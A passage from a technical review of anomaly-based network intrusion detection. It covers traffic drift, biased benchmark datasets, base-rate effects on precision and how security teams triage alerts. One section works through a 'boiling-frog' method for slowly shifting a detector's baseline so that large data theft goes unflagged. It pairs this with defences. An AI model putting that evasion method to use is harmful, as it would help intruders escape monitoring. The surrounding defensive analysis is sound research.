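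An alarm also gives the operator little information about what happened. A detector might report that a computer's web traffic did not match its profile, but the operator needs to know whether this was an attack and whether it broke the site's rules. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the detector's report and what the operator needs to know. A Stanford lecture on their paper illustrates it with a user account that fails to log in 10,000 times. Someone may be guessing passwords, or the user may have changed the password and forgotten to update a script that logs in automatically. If the log holds only the failures, the two cases look the same and no improvement in the detector's score will separate them, so someone has to ask the user. More recent detectors often add to the difficulty. *IDSForge* points out that many compute the score with an opaque function,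 so the analyst cannot see where the boundary of normal lies or which side of it a given feature falls on.

Even the most basic properties of network traffic, such as bandwidth, the length of connections and the mix of applications, vary greatly within one network. Operators can get a steadier baseline by comparing each Monday morning with earlier ones, or by adding up traffic over hours or days, but the totals hide brief events.

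### Bursts, calendars and drift

Aggregating traffic over longer periods helps less than one might expect, because traffic also has bursts that last for days, weeks or months. The operations centre data in *Ruling the Unruly* averaged 46,309 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 75,660. Gates and Taylor mention two standard deviations from the baseline as one possible definition of an anomaly. By that definition, a day would need almost 198,000 alerts, more than four times the average, to count as an anomaly.

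Koumar and colleagues found longer bursts in 4.5 years of records from a small Czech subnet. A few large transfers could dominate a week's volume, and one year's pattern did not repeat in the next. Between April and July 2023, the number of flows rose about tenfold, and 99.5% of the increase came from one address that appeared in April and was gone by the end of July. Koumar and colleagues ruled out a measurement error but do not report what the machine was doing.

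The main part of the study is the longest public record of its kind. It covers 995 days, up to June 2026, on a network that connects Czech universities, schools and public institutions and serves about half a million people a day. The study concerns detectors that forecast a quantity, such as the bytes an institution will send tomorrow, and raise an alarm when the real figure is too far from the forecast. The researchers found that the yearly pattern was stronger than the weekly one for 96.8% of institutions. A detector trained on less than a year of traffic has no full yearly cycle to learn from, so it will raise an alarm when traffic collapses at Christmas unless someone has configured it not to.

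With other years for comparison, Christmas and the summer holidays no longer stood out, typically lying between 0.5 and 1.2 standard units from the model's prediction. A two-week fault in the monitoring equipment (about 3.0) and a reorganisation of the universities' shared wireless service (about 5.6) still did. A good detector should flag both events, since they weren't part of the yearly routine, but an analyst looking for intruders would have counted them as false positives because neither was an attack.

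A single baseline for the whole network would also have been wrong for most of its member institutions. During the summer recess, about a third of them sent less than half their term-time volume, and another 35% sent at least as much as in term. Only 16% fell in the middle range that would seem typical from the network's total. The calendar and the growth trend together explained 44% of the daily variation in that total, so a detector would still have to account for more than half of it.

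Drift is a lasting change in what is normal. People change their habits, services move to new servers, vendors update software, and ordinary AI agents have begun to add traffic. Koumar and colleagues compared the first year of their record with the second and found a statistically significant change in daily flow counts for 82.6% of the 3,541 addresses and other units they could compare. That share is probably too high, because the test treats the days as independent and they aren't. Even so, the average daily flow count fell by about a quarter.

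To measure the effect of drift, they also trained a simple seasonal model on the first year and tested it without updates over the next 20 months, using 40 series with few gaps. Its median error rose from 25.5% to 123.9%. On the scale they used, this means the forecasts went from being wrong by a factor of about 1.3 to a factor of about four. The same kind of model, retrained every 30 days, stayed near 29.5%. These are forecasting errors, not false alarms. An operator could widen the threshold to absorb them, but would then miss more attacks. The 40 series were also among the easier ones to forecast, since the typical address on this network is silent in 95% of ten-minute intervals.

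Programs that identify the service behind an encrypted connection also get worse over time. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a year of traffic from an Internet provider's main lines. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.55 without retraining and 0.86 when it was retrained after each sign of drift. The score fell without any change in the behavior of users or attackers. The largest drop, in March, came from a change in the monitoring equipment. Smaller ones recurred every few months as services replaced the certificates that prove their identity, which changed the size of a connection's first packets.

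Estimates of how fast this happens vary with the protocol and the test. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports a loss of about ten percentage points in three weeks on QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic, and no noticeable loss over three weeks on the older TLS. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested a different classifier on the same collection of QUIC traffic and found that its score rose slightly. That classifier was trained on the first 70% of a four-week record, which left only six days for the test, and the paper warns that a record this short cannot show drift.

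The usual remedy is to retrain, which the Czech results show can work, but retraining has risks. A model that adapts to recent traffic may forget older patterns, and *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) warns that false positives can rise when those patterns return. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) adds that evidence of drift does not prove the retrained model is better than the one it replaces, and that replacing the model is a security decision because all later detection depends on it. In that paper's 13 chronological replays of traffic, however, always updating never did worse than never updating.

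### Moving the baseline slowly

A detector that keeps learning can also learn from an attacker. Suppose it keeps a running average of how much data a computer sends each day. After each day it moves the average a tenth of the way towards that day's volume, and it raises an alarm if the volume exceeds 1.5 times the average. An intruder who keeps the volume at 1.4 times the current average never sets off the alarm, but raises the average by 4% a day. The average doubles in 18 days and reaches ten times its original level in 59. The intruder can then take an amount of data in one day that would have set off the alarm two months earlier.

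In general, if the detector moves its average by a fraction α of the difference each day, and the intruder stays a fraction *k* above the average, the average after *n* days is

bₙ = b₀(1 + αk)ⁿ.

A smaller α slows the intruder down. If the detector's average moves only a hundredth of the way toward that day's volume each day, the tenfold increase takes 19 months. But the detector also adapts more slowly to harmless change. If the computer's ordinary volume doubles permanently, the fast-learning version raises false alarms for four days and the slow one for 41. Comparing the average with last year's would expose the intruder's gradual increase, but on a network like the Czech one it would also flag a lot of ordinary drift.

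Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* applies the idea to a method that learns how traffic on the links of a large network normally rises and falls together, and flags whatever doesn't fit. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested several ways of poisoning the same kind of detector and developed a defence based on statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values. An attacker needs time and enough control over the traffic to shape what the detector learns, so someone who breaks in and leaves within an hour can't use this method.

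### Narrow baselines

Sommer and Paxson advised narrowing the task rather than giving up on machine learning. Before choosing a method, a designer should decide which attacks to look for, in what kind of network, how skilled the attackers are and how much harm a missed attack would do. The designer should then choose features based on those attacks. The Stanford lecture contrasts two designs. One flags packets that have an unusual mix of byte values, with no stated reason why attacks should have one. The other examines the values that visitors send to a web application. It measures their length, because an attack that overflows a program's memory has to include code and padding, and it counts characters, because an attempt to reach forbidden directories contains many dots and slashes. An alarm from the second design also comes with a possible explanation, which narrows the semantic gap.

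Gates and Taylor similarly advised deciding which malicious activities matter, working out which of their characteristics would be unusual, and looking for those. They also suggested the reverse approach of recognising legitimate traffic, filtering it out, and analysing the rest. A detector designed for particular attacks is less able to catch unexpected ones, and catching those was the reason for using anomaly detection.

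A designer can avoid part of that loss by narrowing the setting without limiting the kinds of attack to look for. A single program, or a server that answers one type of request, has a small range of normal behaviour, and any departure from it is worth checking. A broader baseline has to cover more variety. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (Wilkinson and Thomson, 2025) found that the traffic labelled harmless in three public test collections fell into several distinct groups, although giving a classifier information about the groups did not improve its results.

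Industrial networks are among the most promising settings for anomaly detection because many of their machines repeat the same exchanges all day. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) describes various effective neural-network detectors for industrial control systems and reports that such detectors are harder to poison gradually than learning systems in other fields.

Normal traffic on an industrial network can vary more than the training data suggests. *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested several detectors on encrypted machine-to-machine traffic in a private industrial 5G network. Under steady conditions, their false positive rates were between 3.5% and 4.9%. When the devices' connections to the network changed in harmless ways, with no attack under way, the rates rose to between 8.0% and 9.2%. Alarm scores often jumped while the network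 was handling such a change or just after. Even the steady-state rates were several thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson had asked for, although his rate was for events and this test used time windows, which are not the same unit.

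## Why benchmark scores overstate precision in the field

The error rates in papers on intrusion detection usually come from public collections of recorded traffic, with each flow labelled as harmless or part of an attack. Researchers need these labels to count false alarms. But the collections contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a working network does, and in many of them the attacks are unrealistically easy to recognise. Bayes' theorem can correct a published precision for the excess of attacks but not for the easy data, because easy data makes the detection rate and the false positive rate themselves wrong.

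### The DARPA and KDD data

The first widely used benchmark datasets came from evaluations Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. The laboratory built a small network, generated traffic meant to resemble that of a US Air Force base, and launched attacks at known times, so it could label the traffic from the attack schedule. For the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, researchers converted the 1998 recordings into about five million training records, one per connection, with 41 features each. About 80% of these records were attacks, because flooding attacks produce so many.

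In 2000, McHugh criticized the harmless traffic as well as the attacks. The laboratory had published no measurements showing that its traffic resembled a real base's, and real networks carry a lot of malformed and odd traffic that a simulation may leave out. Because false alarms come from harmless traffic, a detector tested on unusually tidy traffic may raise fewer of them than it would on a real network.

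In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of the KDD training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They trained 21 models, all of which classified the same 86% of the test records correctly, leaving little room to tell a good method from a poor one. Their replacement, NSL-KDD, drops the duplicates and favours harder records, but it still consists of simulated traffic from 1998. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) found that the DARPA recordings and their derivatives were still the most used datasets in the literature, and researchers were still testing on NSL-KDD in 2026.

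### Faults in the newer collections

CICIDS2017, one of the most popular successors, contains a working week of staged traffic from a Canadian laboratory. Engelen and colleagues audited it in 2021 and released a corrected version. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), they found systematic errors in the labels and in how software had assembled packets into flows. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that some types of attack were recognisable from a single feature, such as a flow duration of zero.

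Cleaning the data can remove most examples of an attack. The original dataset has 2,180 flows labelled as attacks on web applications, while the corrected version has 104, not counting failed attempts. The corrected version also has about 231,000 flows of port scanning and infiltration. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 7,695 port scans and 36 infiltrations.

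Other datasets have similar faults. Flood and colleagues (2024) found six recurring problems in seven popular ones. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists them as features with too little variety, features that largely repeat one another, unclear ground truth, traffic that collapses into a few patterns, artificial diversity, and wrong labels. Public datasets also include only 33% of known attacks, according to an estimate cited in *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

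A machine-learning detector will use any difference between attacks and harmless traffic, including differences that exist only in the laboratory. In UNSW-NB15, a dataset from an Australian testbed, Bouke and colleagues found that one header field almost separates the two classes by itself, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989. The field is the time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one, and its values reflect how the testbed was wired. Alemayehu and colleagues found that 99.8% of the test records in Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial traffic, also occurred in the training data. In CICIoT23, a feature that should record the time between packets behaved more like a record of when the traffic was captured.

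Arp and colleagues used a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices, to show how easy such data can be. The recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine other devices. They compared Kitsune, a detector that feeds 115 features per packet to a set of neural networks, with a simple rule that only counts packets over ten-second periods and flags unusual counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the simple rule caught 99.6%. The infection caused an obvious jump in traffic, and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues do not suggest that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where its packets would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

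### Tests that resemble the training data

An attack tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If a researcher shuffles all the flows and sets aside 30% for testing, many test flows will have near-duplicates in the training data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measured the effect on CICIDS2017. With a random split, the best F1 score was 0.997, as high as in earlier papers. Campos then held out one attack campaign at a time and trained on the others, and the best score fell to 0.596. With corrected labels it was 0.949.

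The table shows the models that produced these three scores. The false positive rates and the last column follow from Campos's precision, recall and flow counts.

| Test on CICIDS2017 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, original labels | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 9% |
| Campaigns held out, original labels | 47.4% | 2.9% | 80.1% | 0.2% |
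| Campaigns held out, corrected labels | 91.2% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 3% |

Leakage from training to test data does not explain the whole drop. The collection doesn't identify campaigns, so Campos had to approximate them. Some held-out campaigns used tools that the model had never seen, which makes the test stricter than a deployment where attackers reuse familiar tools. The corrected data also keeps only successful attacks, which may be easier to recognise. But even with the more favourable random split, more than 90% of the alarms would be false at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

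Scores also depend on whether the test traffic comes later than the training traffic. Bouke and colleagues trained a model on Monday to Thursday of the same week and tested it on Friday, which contains floods and port scans that the earlier days only partly represent. The model had caught 99.8% of attacks in ordinary cross-validation, but on Friday it caught 8%, with almost no false alarms. It still scored most attacks higher than most harmless flows, but the attacks' scores had dropped below the alarm threshold. A single summary figure can hide such a failure. When Bouke and colleagues withheld whole families of attacks from training, the detection rate fell to zero, but the F1 score stayed above 0.998 because they weighted it by class size and most flows were harmless.

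### Collections where attacks outnumber harmless traffic

Even with perfect labels and a fair split, a benchmark dataset would still have the wrong proportions of attack and benign traffic. The table gives the ratio of the two in several dataset versions used in 2026, and the precision that a hypothetical detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have on each.

| Collection | Attacks per harmless record | Precision |
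|---|---|---|
| CICDDoS2019, part of one day (*BARS*) | 370 | 99.997% |
| CICDDoS2019, a redistributed version (Alemayehu and colleagues) | 3.4 | 99.7% |
| UNSW-NB15, packaged subset (*BARS*) | 2.1 | 99.5% |
| CICIDS2017 (*BARS*) | 0.21 | 95% |
| UNSW-NB15, full collection (Campos) | 0.14 | 93% |
| A network where 1 event in 10,000 is an attack | 0.0001 | 0.9% |

The ratio of attacks to harmless records varies between versions of a dataset as well as between datasets. UNSW-NB15 has about two attacks per harmless record in the packaged subset of 258,000 records, but about seven harmless records per attack in the full set of 2.5 million. Both ratios depend on how long the laboratory ran its attack tools and which records someone later selected, so neither is an estimate of how common attacks are on real networks.

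When most records in a benchmark are attacks, even a poor detector can have high precision. One of the detectors in *BARS* caught 97% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 but wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless traffic. At 2.1 attacks per harmless record, those rates give a precision of 86%. If only 1 in 10,000 records were an attack, precision would fall to 0.03%, or more than 3,000 false alarms for each attack caught.

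Researchers sometimes change the proportions of harmless and attack flows in a dataset. Campos reduced the imbalance in CICIDS2018, a successor to CICIDS2017, by cutting the harmless flows from about 13.5 million to two million. A model trained on CICIDS2017 then had a precision of 90% on the reduced dataset. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless flows. At that rate, its precision would have been about 56% with all 13.5 million harmless flows included.

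Selecting by time has a similar effect. To fit computer logs into a language model's input, *HIDBench* keeps only the period of the attack and equally long periods before and after it. Malicious events still make up as little as 0.004% of some extracts, but the test does not measure how many false alarms a model would raise in the weeks when nobody attacks.

### Correcting a published score

If a paper reports its error counts, readers can recalculate the precision for a more realistic base rate. Alemayehu and colleagues trained a GRU, a small neural network that reads records in sequence, to recognise floods aimed at industrial networks. It classifies each flow using a window of that flow and the 15 before it. On CICDDoS2019, it raised 240 false alarms on 42,623 harmless windows and missed 42 of 21,547 attack windows. Its accuracy was 99.56%, its false positive rate 0.56% and its detection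 rate 99.81%. Because a third of the windows were attacks, its precision in the test was 98.9%.

Suppose instead that one flow in 10,000 belongs to an attack. With the same error rates, Bayes' theorem gives a precision of about 1.8%. Accuracy would hardly change, at 99.44%. The researchers' test network carried 340 flows a second, or about 29 million a day. At that rate, the detector would correctly flag about 2,900 flows a day and wrongly flag about 165,000.

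These are flagged flows, and one investigation can cover many of them. A flood produces a burst of attack flows, and operators would normally group alarms by source or time, which Alemayehu and colleagues note would reduce the load. Grouping would help less if the false alarms were scattered over many computers and hours.

The researchers made the same correction for their main detector, which combines the GRU with a short decision tree. They set its threshold on separate data to keep the false positive rate on that data below either 1% or 0.1%. The last row of the table extends their results.

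| Base rate | Precision with a 1% ceiling | Precision with a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 28% |

The paper concludes that the 1% ceiling is too loose for unattended use, since it produced about 7,400 false alerts an hour at 340 flows a second. The stricter ceiling reduced this to 313 an hour, while the share of attack windows missed rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. The paper recommends the stricter ceiling and finds that the choice of ceiling mattered far more than the choice of model.

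The figure of 313 is uncertain because it implies a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or only 11 false alarms in 42,623 harmless windows. Even the rate for the looser ceiling is uncertain, because the false alarms were concentrated in a few of the 17 files. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the rate ran from 0.16% to 1.78%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 38%.

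Correcting for the base rate also assumes that the error rates will be the same on the operator's network, and the correction cannot show in advance whether they will be. When Alemayehu and colleagues tested the GRU on a different day's recordings, its false positive rate rose to 45%. They attribute this mostly to one file whose records were in random order, which mixed attack flows into windows labelled harmless, and less to any change in the traffic. The false positive rate of the decision tree, which reads only the latest flow, stayed at 0.4%.

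### How often papers make these errors

Arp and colleagues checked 30 security papers for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. They judged that 10% of the papers ignored the base rate when interpreting results. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90%. In 73%, the model had benefited in some way from information that would not be available in practice, such as future data or the test set. Papers discussed only 22% of the errors they contained. The sample was not random and only four of the papers were about network intrusion, but all 30 came from the four leading security conferences, so papers from weaker venues are unlikely to do better.

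No later review has repeated the base-rate count on a comparable sample, but several have counted related errors. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for a different set of errors in security research that uses or studies language models. Leakage of test data into training was among the most common, and the papers it reviewed discussed only 15.7% of the errors that were present or likely present.

Many papers do not report enough for a reader to make the correction. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, tried to recover both error rates from 21 papers on intrusion detection with quantum computing methods. They succeeded for five, which is a minimum because they could not obtain the full text of six papers. Of the 24 results they recovered, ten came from matrices that the original papers described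 as training results, and four came from detectors that the developers had adjusted after seeing the test results.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines the code of nine detectors that look for intrusions in records of how a computer's programs, files and network connections interact. In four of them, the code used the test labels to choose which version of the model or which threshold to report. When the researchers removed one such practice, picking the best stage of training by its test score, a summary measure of precision fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

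They also found that the detector ThreaTrace scored a precision of 93.8% on a DARPA recording made much later than the 1998 data, although only seven of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The scoring method counted every labelled item within two steps of an alarm as detected, which turned 994 alarms into 12,847 detections. It also ignored false alarms within two steps of a labelled item. An alarm near the attack may still help an analyst, but the 93.8% does not measure the share of alarms that are real.

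### How many clean events a low rate requires

A test with no false alarms at all does not prove that the false positive rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *f* and the test contains *n* independent harmless events. Each passes without an alarm with probability 1 − f, so the chance of no false alarms is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* for which this chance is only 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

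f ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a detector must process about 300,000 independent harmless events without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets Axelsson's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000 events, and two raise it to about 630,000.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give the exact requirements for higher rates: 299 events for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The six results they considered most suitable for this calculation came from tests with 6,000 or 9,251 harmless records, so even a perfect score on the larger test could not have supported a rate of 0.01%. Only one of the six supported a rate below 1%, and only if the records were independent, which was not verified.

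The same arithmetic applies to detectors that set their threshold at the highest score seen on *n* clean events. If later harmless events come from the same distribution, each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold, so the amount of clean data determines the false positive rate. Moon and colleagues demonstrated this by setting one detector's threshold with only part of its day of clean data. The median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although neither the model nor the test scores had changed.

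Network events are not independent, which makes the true requirement larger. If a backup program opens 1,000 similar connections, a detector that accepts the first will probably accept the rest, so the 1,000 connections provide little more evidence than one. In general, if events come in groups of *m* and the detector's errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* events are worth only about

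n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.02, a test needs about 21 times as many events.

Alemayehu and colleagues estimated how many independent windows their test sets were equivalent to by resampling their results in blocks of neighbouring windows. The 469,029 test windows from CICIoT23 were equivalent to about 25,000 independent ones, a factor of 18. The 306,051 from the separate day of CICDDoS2019 were equivalent to about 1,900, a factor of 161. These factors concern accuracy on two collections and may not apply to false alarms elsewhere. If they did, demonstrating Axelsson's rate would require between 5.5 million and 48 million clean windows.

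At 340 flows a second, a network would produce even the larger number in less than two days. But those two days might not include the monthly backup, a software update or the start of term, and a detector can raise all its false alarms during such events. CICIDS2017 contains about 2.3 million harmless flows. If they were independent, they could support a false-positive rate of about 1 in 750,000 by the rule of three. But they all come from one laboratory in one week, so they are closer to a single observation for predicting false alarms on other networks.

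## How alarms are checked and when acting on one pays

Most detectors on working networks only raise alarms. Analysts in a security operations centre then decide which ones deserve a response, so the harm from false alarms depends on how the analysts work and how burdensome each response is.

### From the queue to a decision

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found a similar process at all seven centres where they interviewed staff. A central system gathers the detectors' output, computer logs and background information such as vulnerability scan results. It combines related alerts using rules the staff have written, and puts the resulting alarm in a queue. An analyst picks it up, often following a written procedure called a playbook, and looks for context, such as what the machine does, who owns it and whether anyone has changed it recently. An alarm about an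 attack on Linux means little if the target runs Windows. The analyst then closes the alarm or escalates it to a senior colleague. At a company that monitors other firms' networks, the customer usually decides how to respond.

Much of the context needed to check an alarm is not in the network data. One analyst investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. In another case, a new security tool caused a surge of diagnostic messages that puzzled a team, and the networking staff who sat next to them didn't know the cause either.

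Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed how a real break-in passed through this process at a US supercomputing centre. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside computers. An analyst noticed at 7:11 and cut the server off. By then there were 1,101 alerts, all but one of them about that server, while the average machine had 0.14 in four hours. About an hour later, an outside service confirmed that a file the intruder had downloaded was malicious. Without the scanning, the centre might not have noticed the break-in.

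This break-in alone accounts for almost all of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks over 20 months. Their figure of 0.01% is a share of alerts, so it does not mean that a successful attack happened every day. The centre had 11 successful attacks in about four years, and its network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

In the same 20 months, the centre's equipment dealt with 45% of alerts automatically, mostly by blocking the sender. About 13,800 a day remained for a team of nine. At the 12 alerts an hour Erbacher assumed, reading them all would take 1,150 hours of work a day, so analysts have to handle alerts in groups or leave most unread.

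*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) follows alerts through a company that monitored hundreds of networks. The daily averages below are calculated from the paper's totals for mid-2009 to mid-2018.

| Stage | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 62 million | 19,000 |
| Alerts that analysts judged worth a closer look | 740,000 | 230 |
| Investigations, each covering one or more alerts | 150,000 | 46 |
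| Investigations that found a significant risk | 13,500 | 4 |

Analysts labelled only 16% of the investigations as false positives, but that figure makes the alarms look more accurate than they were, because the researchers counted nearly all the others as true positives, including those that analysts had labelled "not interesting". We also cannot tell from these figures how many real attacks were among the 98.8% of alerts that nobody looked at closely.

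A first look at an alert takes minutes. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a test of an AI aid for analysts, participants without the aid spent an average of 187 seconds on each alert. A full investigation takes much longer. The supercomputing centre discovered two thirds of the successful attacks against it on the day they began, but then needed 53 days on average to work out what had happened. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning, while more attacks began outside working hours than within them, so some alarms probably went unchecked until staff arrived.

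### Wrong alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21. They recruited through their own contacts, and most of the security operations centres were in Britain and belonged to security companies, so the results are better evidence of how analysts think than of how often alarms are false. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one respondent put real threats at 1 alert in 100 and another at 50 in 200.

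An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found, surprisingly, that analysts did not see false positives as a major problem. The interviews suggest why. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where no security-related event took place, from what one of them called a benign trigger, where the detector correctly found what it was designed to find but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of Java is right every time it fires, but many companies ignore it because they know they run old versions and have decided to keep them. Several interviewees used "false positive" for both, and most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers.

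The supercomputing centre's records support this. Of the alerts, 49% had a business reason and were benign triggers, and Yang and colleagues could not explain another 24%, so at most about a quarter were simply wrong.

For someone looking for intruders, wrong alarms and benign triggers lower precision equally, but they need different remedies. A more accurate detector raises fewer wrong alarms but just as many benign triggers. To reduce benign triggers, the site has to update its Java, record an exception or give the detector more context. Legitimate AI agents will probably add new ones. The line between the two is not always clear. One customer sold folding tables, and each sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule correctly matched the text it was written to match, but wrongly flagged the sale as an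 attack.

### How centres manage their rules

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023, *Alert Alchemy*) interviewed 17 people who write or revise detection rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it produced, and 16 by its false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Analysts see false alarms every day but have almost no way of learning what a rule has missed. One company tests new rules on its largest customers' networks and treats an absence of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written, although a rule that could never fire would also produce no alerts.

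Security teams have practical reasons to prefer rules that raise few alerts. One vendor supplied a rule that flagged every use of an outdated file-sharing protocol. Many companies still used the protocol legitimately, and the alerts overwhelmed the monitoring company's systems. At another organisation, first-line analysts filtered about 300 alerts a day down to five for senior staff, and the number of alerts almost exactly matched what the team could process. More rules would have covered more threats, but the analysts could not have kept up with the extra alerts.

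Switching off the noisiest rules can also remove most of the alerts that lead to investigations. In the records that Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán studied, 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the alerts and more than 80% of the investigations. The usual compromise is to keep a noisy rule but add an exclusion for the harmless program that sets it off. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traced nine years of changes to a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long whether or not another rule in the collection covered the same type of attack. Each one may have been sensible when someone added it, but nobody is responsible for removing them, and together they steadily reduce what the rules can detect.

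### What false alarms do to attention

People who often hear false alarms may stop trusting the system, and then respond more slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the cry-wolf phenomenon. In laboratory studies, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms. If someone responds to 25% of alarms chosen at random, they miss 75% of the real ones.

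Rarity also affects people's judgment, even when no alarm system is involved. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) had people look for a perfect letter T among Ls in 1,000 images. Depending on the condition, the T appeared in 500 images, 100, ten or only the last. As targets became rarer, observers grew more inclined to answer that there was none. In earlier research they cite, with targets in as few as 0.078% of images, observers found fewer than 27% of the targets. Their second experiment, which used videos of alarms at a guarded perimeter, showed a similar bias, but it had only 12 participants and the intruders were too easy to spot.

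*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports the most direct test with network alarms. Fifty-two volunteers in two groups, many of them students, judged alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Both groups saw 50 alarms plus two attention checks, and the researchers excluded one volunteer who failed the attention check.

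| | Half the alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms in the set | 25 | 7 |
| Real alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalations that were correct (mean) | 80% | 42% |
| All judgements correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole set (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in real alarms escalated was not statistically significant, though with only seven real alarms in one set, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of the fall in the share of escalations that were correct follows from Bayes' theorem, although the paper treats it as a sign that false alarms hurt analysts' performance. The first group wrongly escalated about 20% of the false alarms it saw. With the same error rates on the second set, it would have escalated about 5.5 real alarms and 8.4 false ones, which is 39% correct and close to the 42% observed.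 The second group judged alarms about as well as the first but had more false ones to judge. It was slower, however, taking 21 seconds per alarm instead of 16.

Axelsson assumed that operators can tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false. The experiment took its 50% condition from him, but it compared only two levels, so it cannot show where a limit lies. Research on other warnings is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, and some of the simulator studies it cites found that drivers complied about equally at different false alarm rates. Security centres also keep operating when far more than half of their alarms are false. Axelsson's 50% is best read as a cautious design target, although analysts can keep processing alarms while overlooking the important ones. In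 2013 a centre in Bangalore escalated an alarm about malware at the US retailer Target, but the company's staff in Minneapolis took no action, and the intruders stole customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the new detector. It could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function.

### The threshold for acting

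Disabling automatic deletion may have been reasonable, because how sure someone needs to be depends on what the response costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real. Let *B* be the loss averted by acting on a real alarm, after subtracting the cost of the response, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it pays when

pB > (1 − p)C.

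Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives p(B + C) > C, or

p > C / (B + C).

If nothing else is known about an alarm, *p* is the detector's precision. The table applies the rule to a detector with 2% precision, using invented costs.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Act if *p* exceeds | Average result per alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute check by an analyst | $5 | $20,000 | 0.025% | gain of $395 |
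| Disconnecting one laptop for an hour | $200 | $20,000 | 1% | gain of $204 |
| Shutting down an online shop for a day | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% | loss of $45,000 |

At 2% precision there are 49 false alarms for each real one, so a response is worthwhile only if *B* is more than 49 times *C*. The check averts a loss only if the analyst recognises the attack, but it would meet this condition even if the analyst recognised only one attack in ten. The shutdown falls far short of it. To raise *p* from 2% to 20%, a check would have to be about 12 times as likely to confirm a real attack as a false alarm. The ratio for volunteers in the login experiment was about four, which would raise *p* to only 7.5%.

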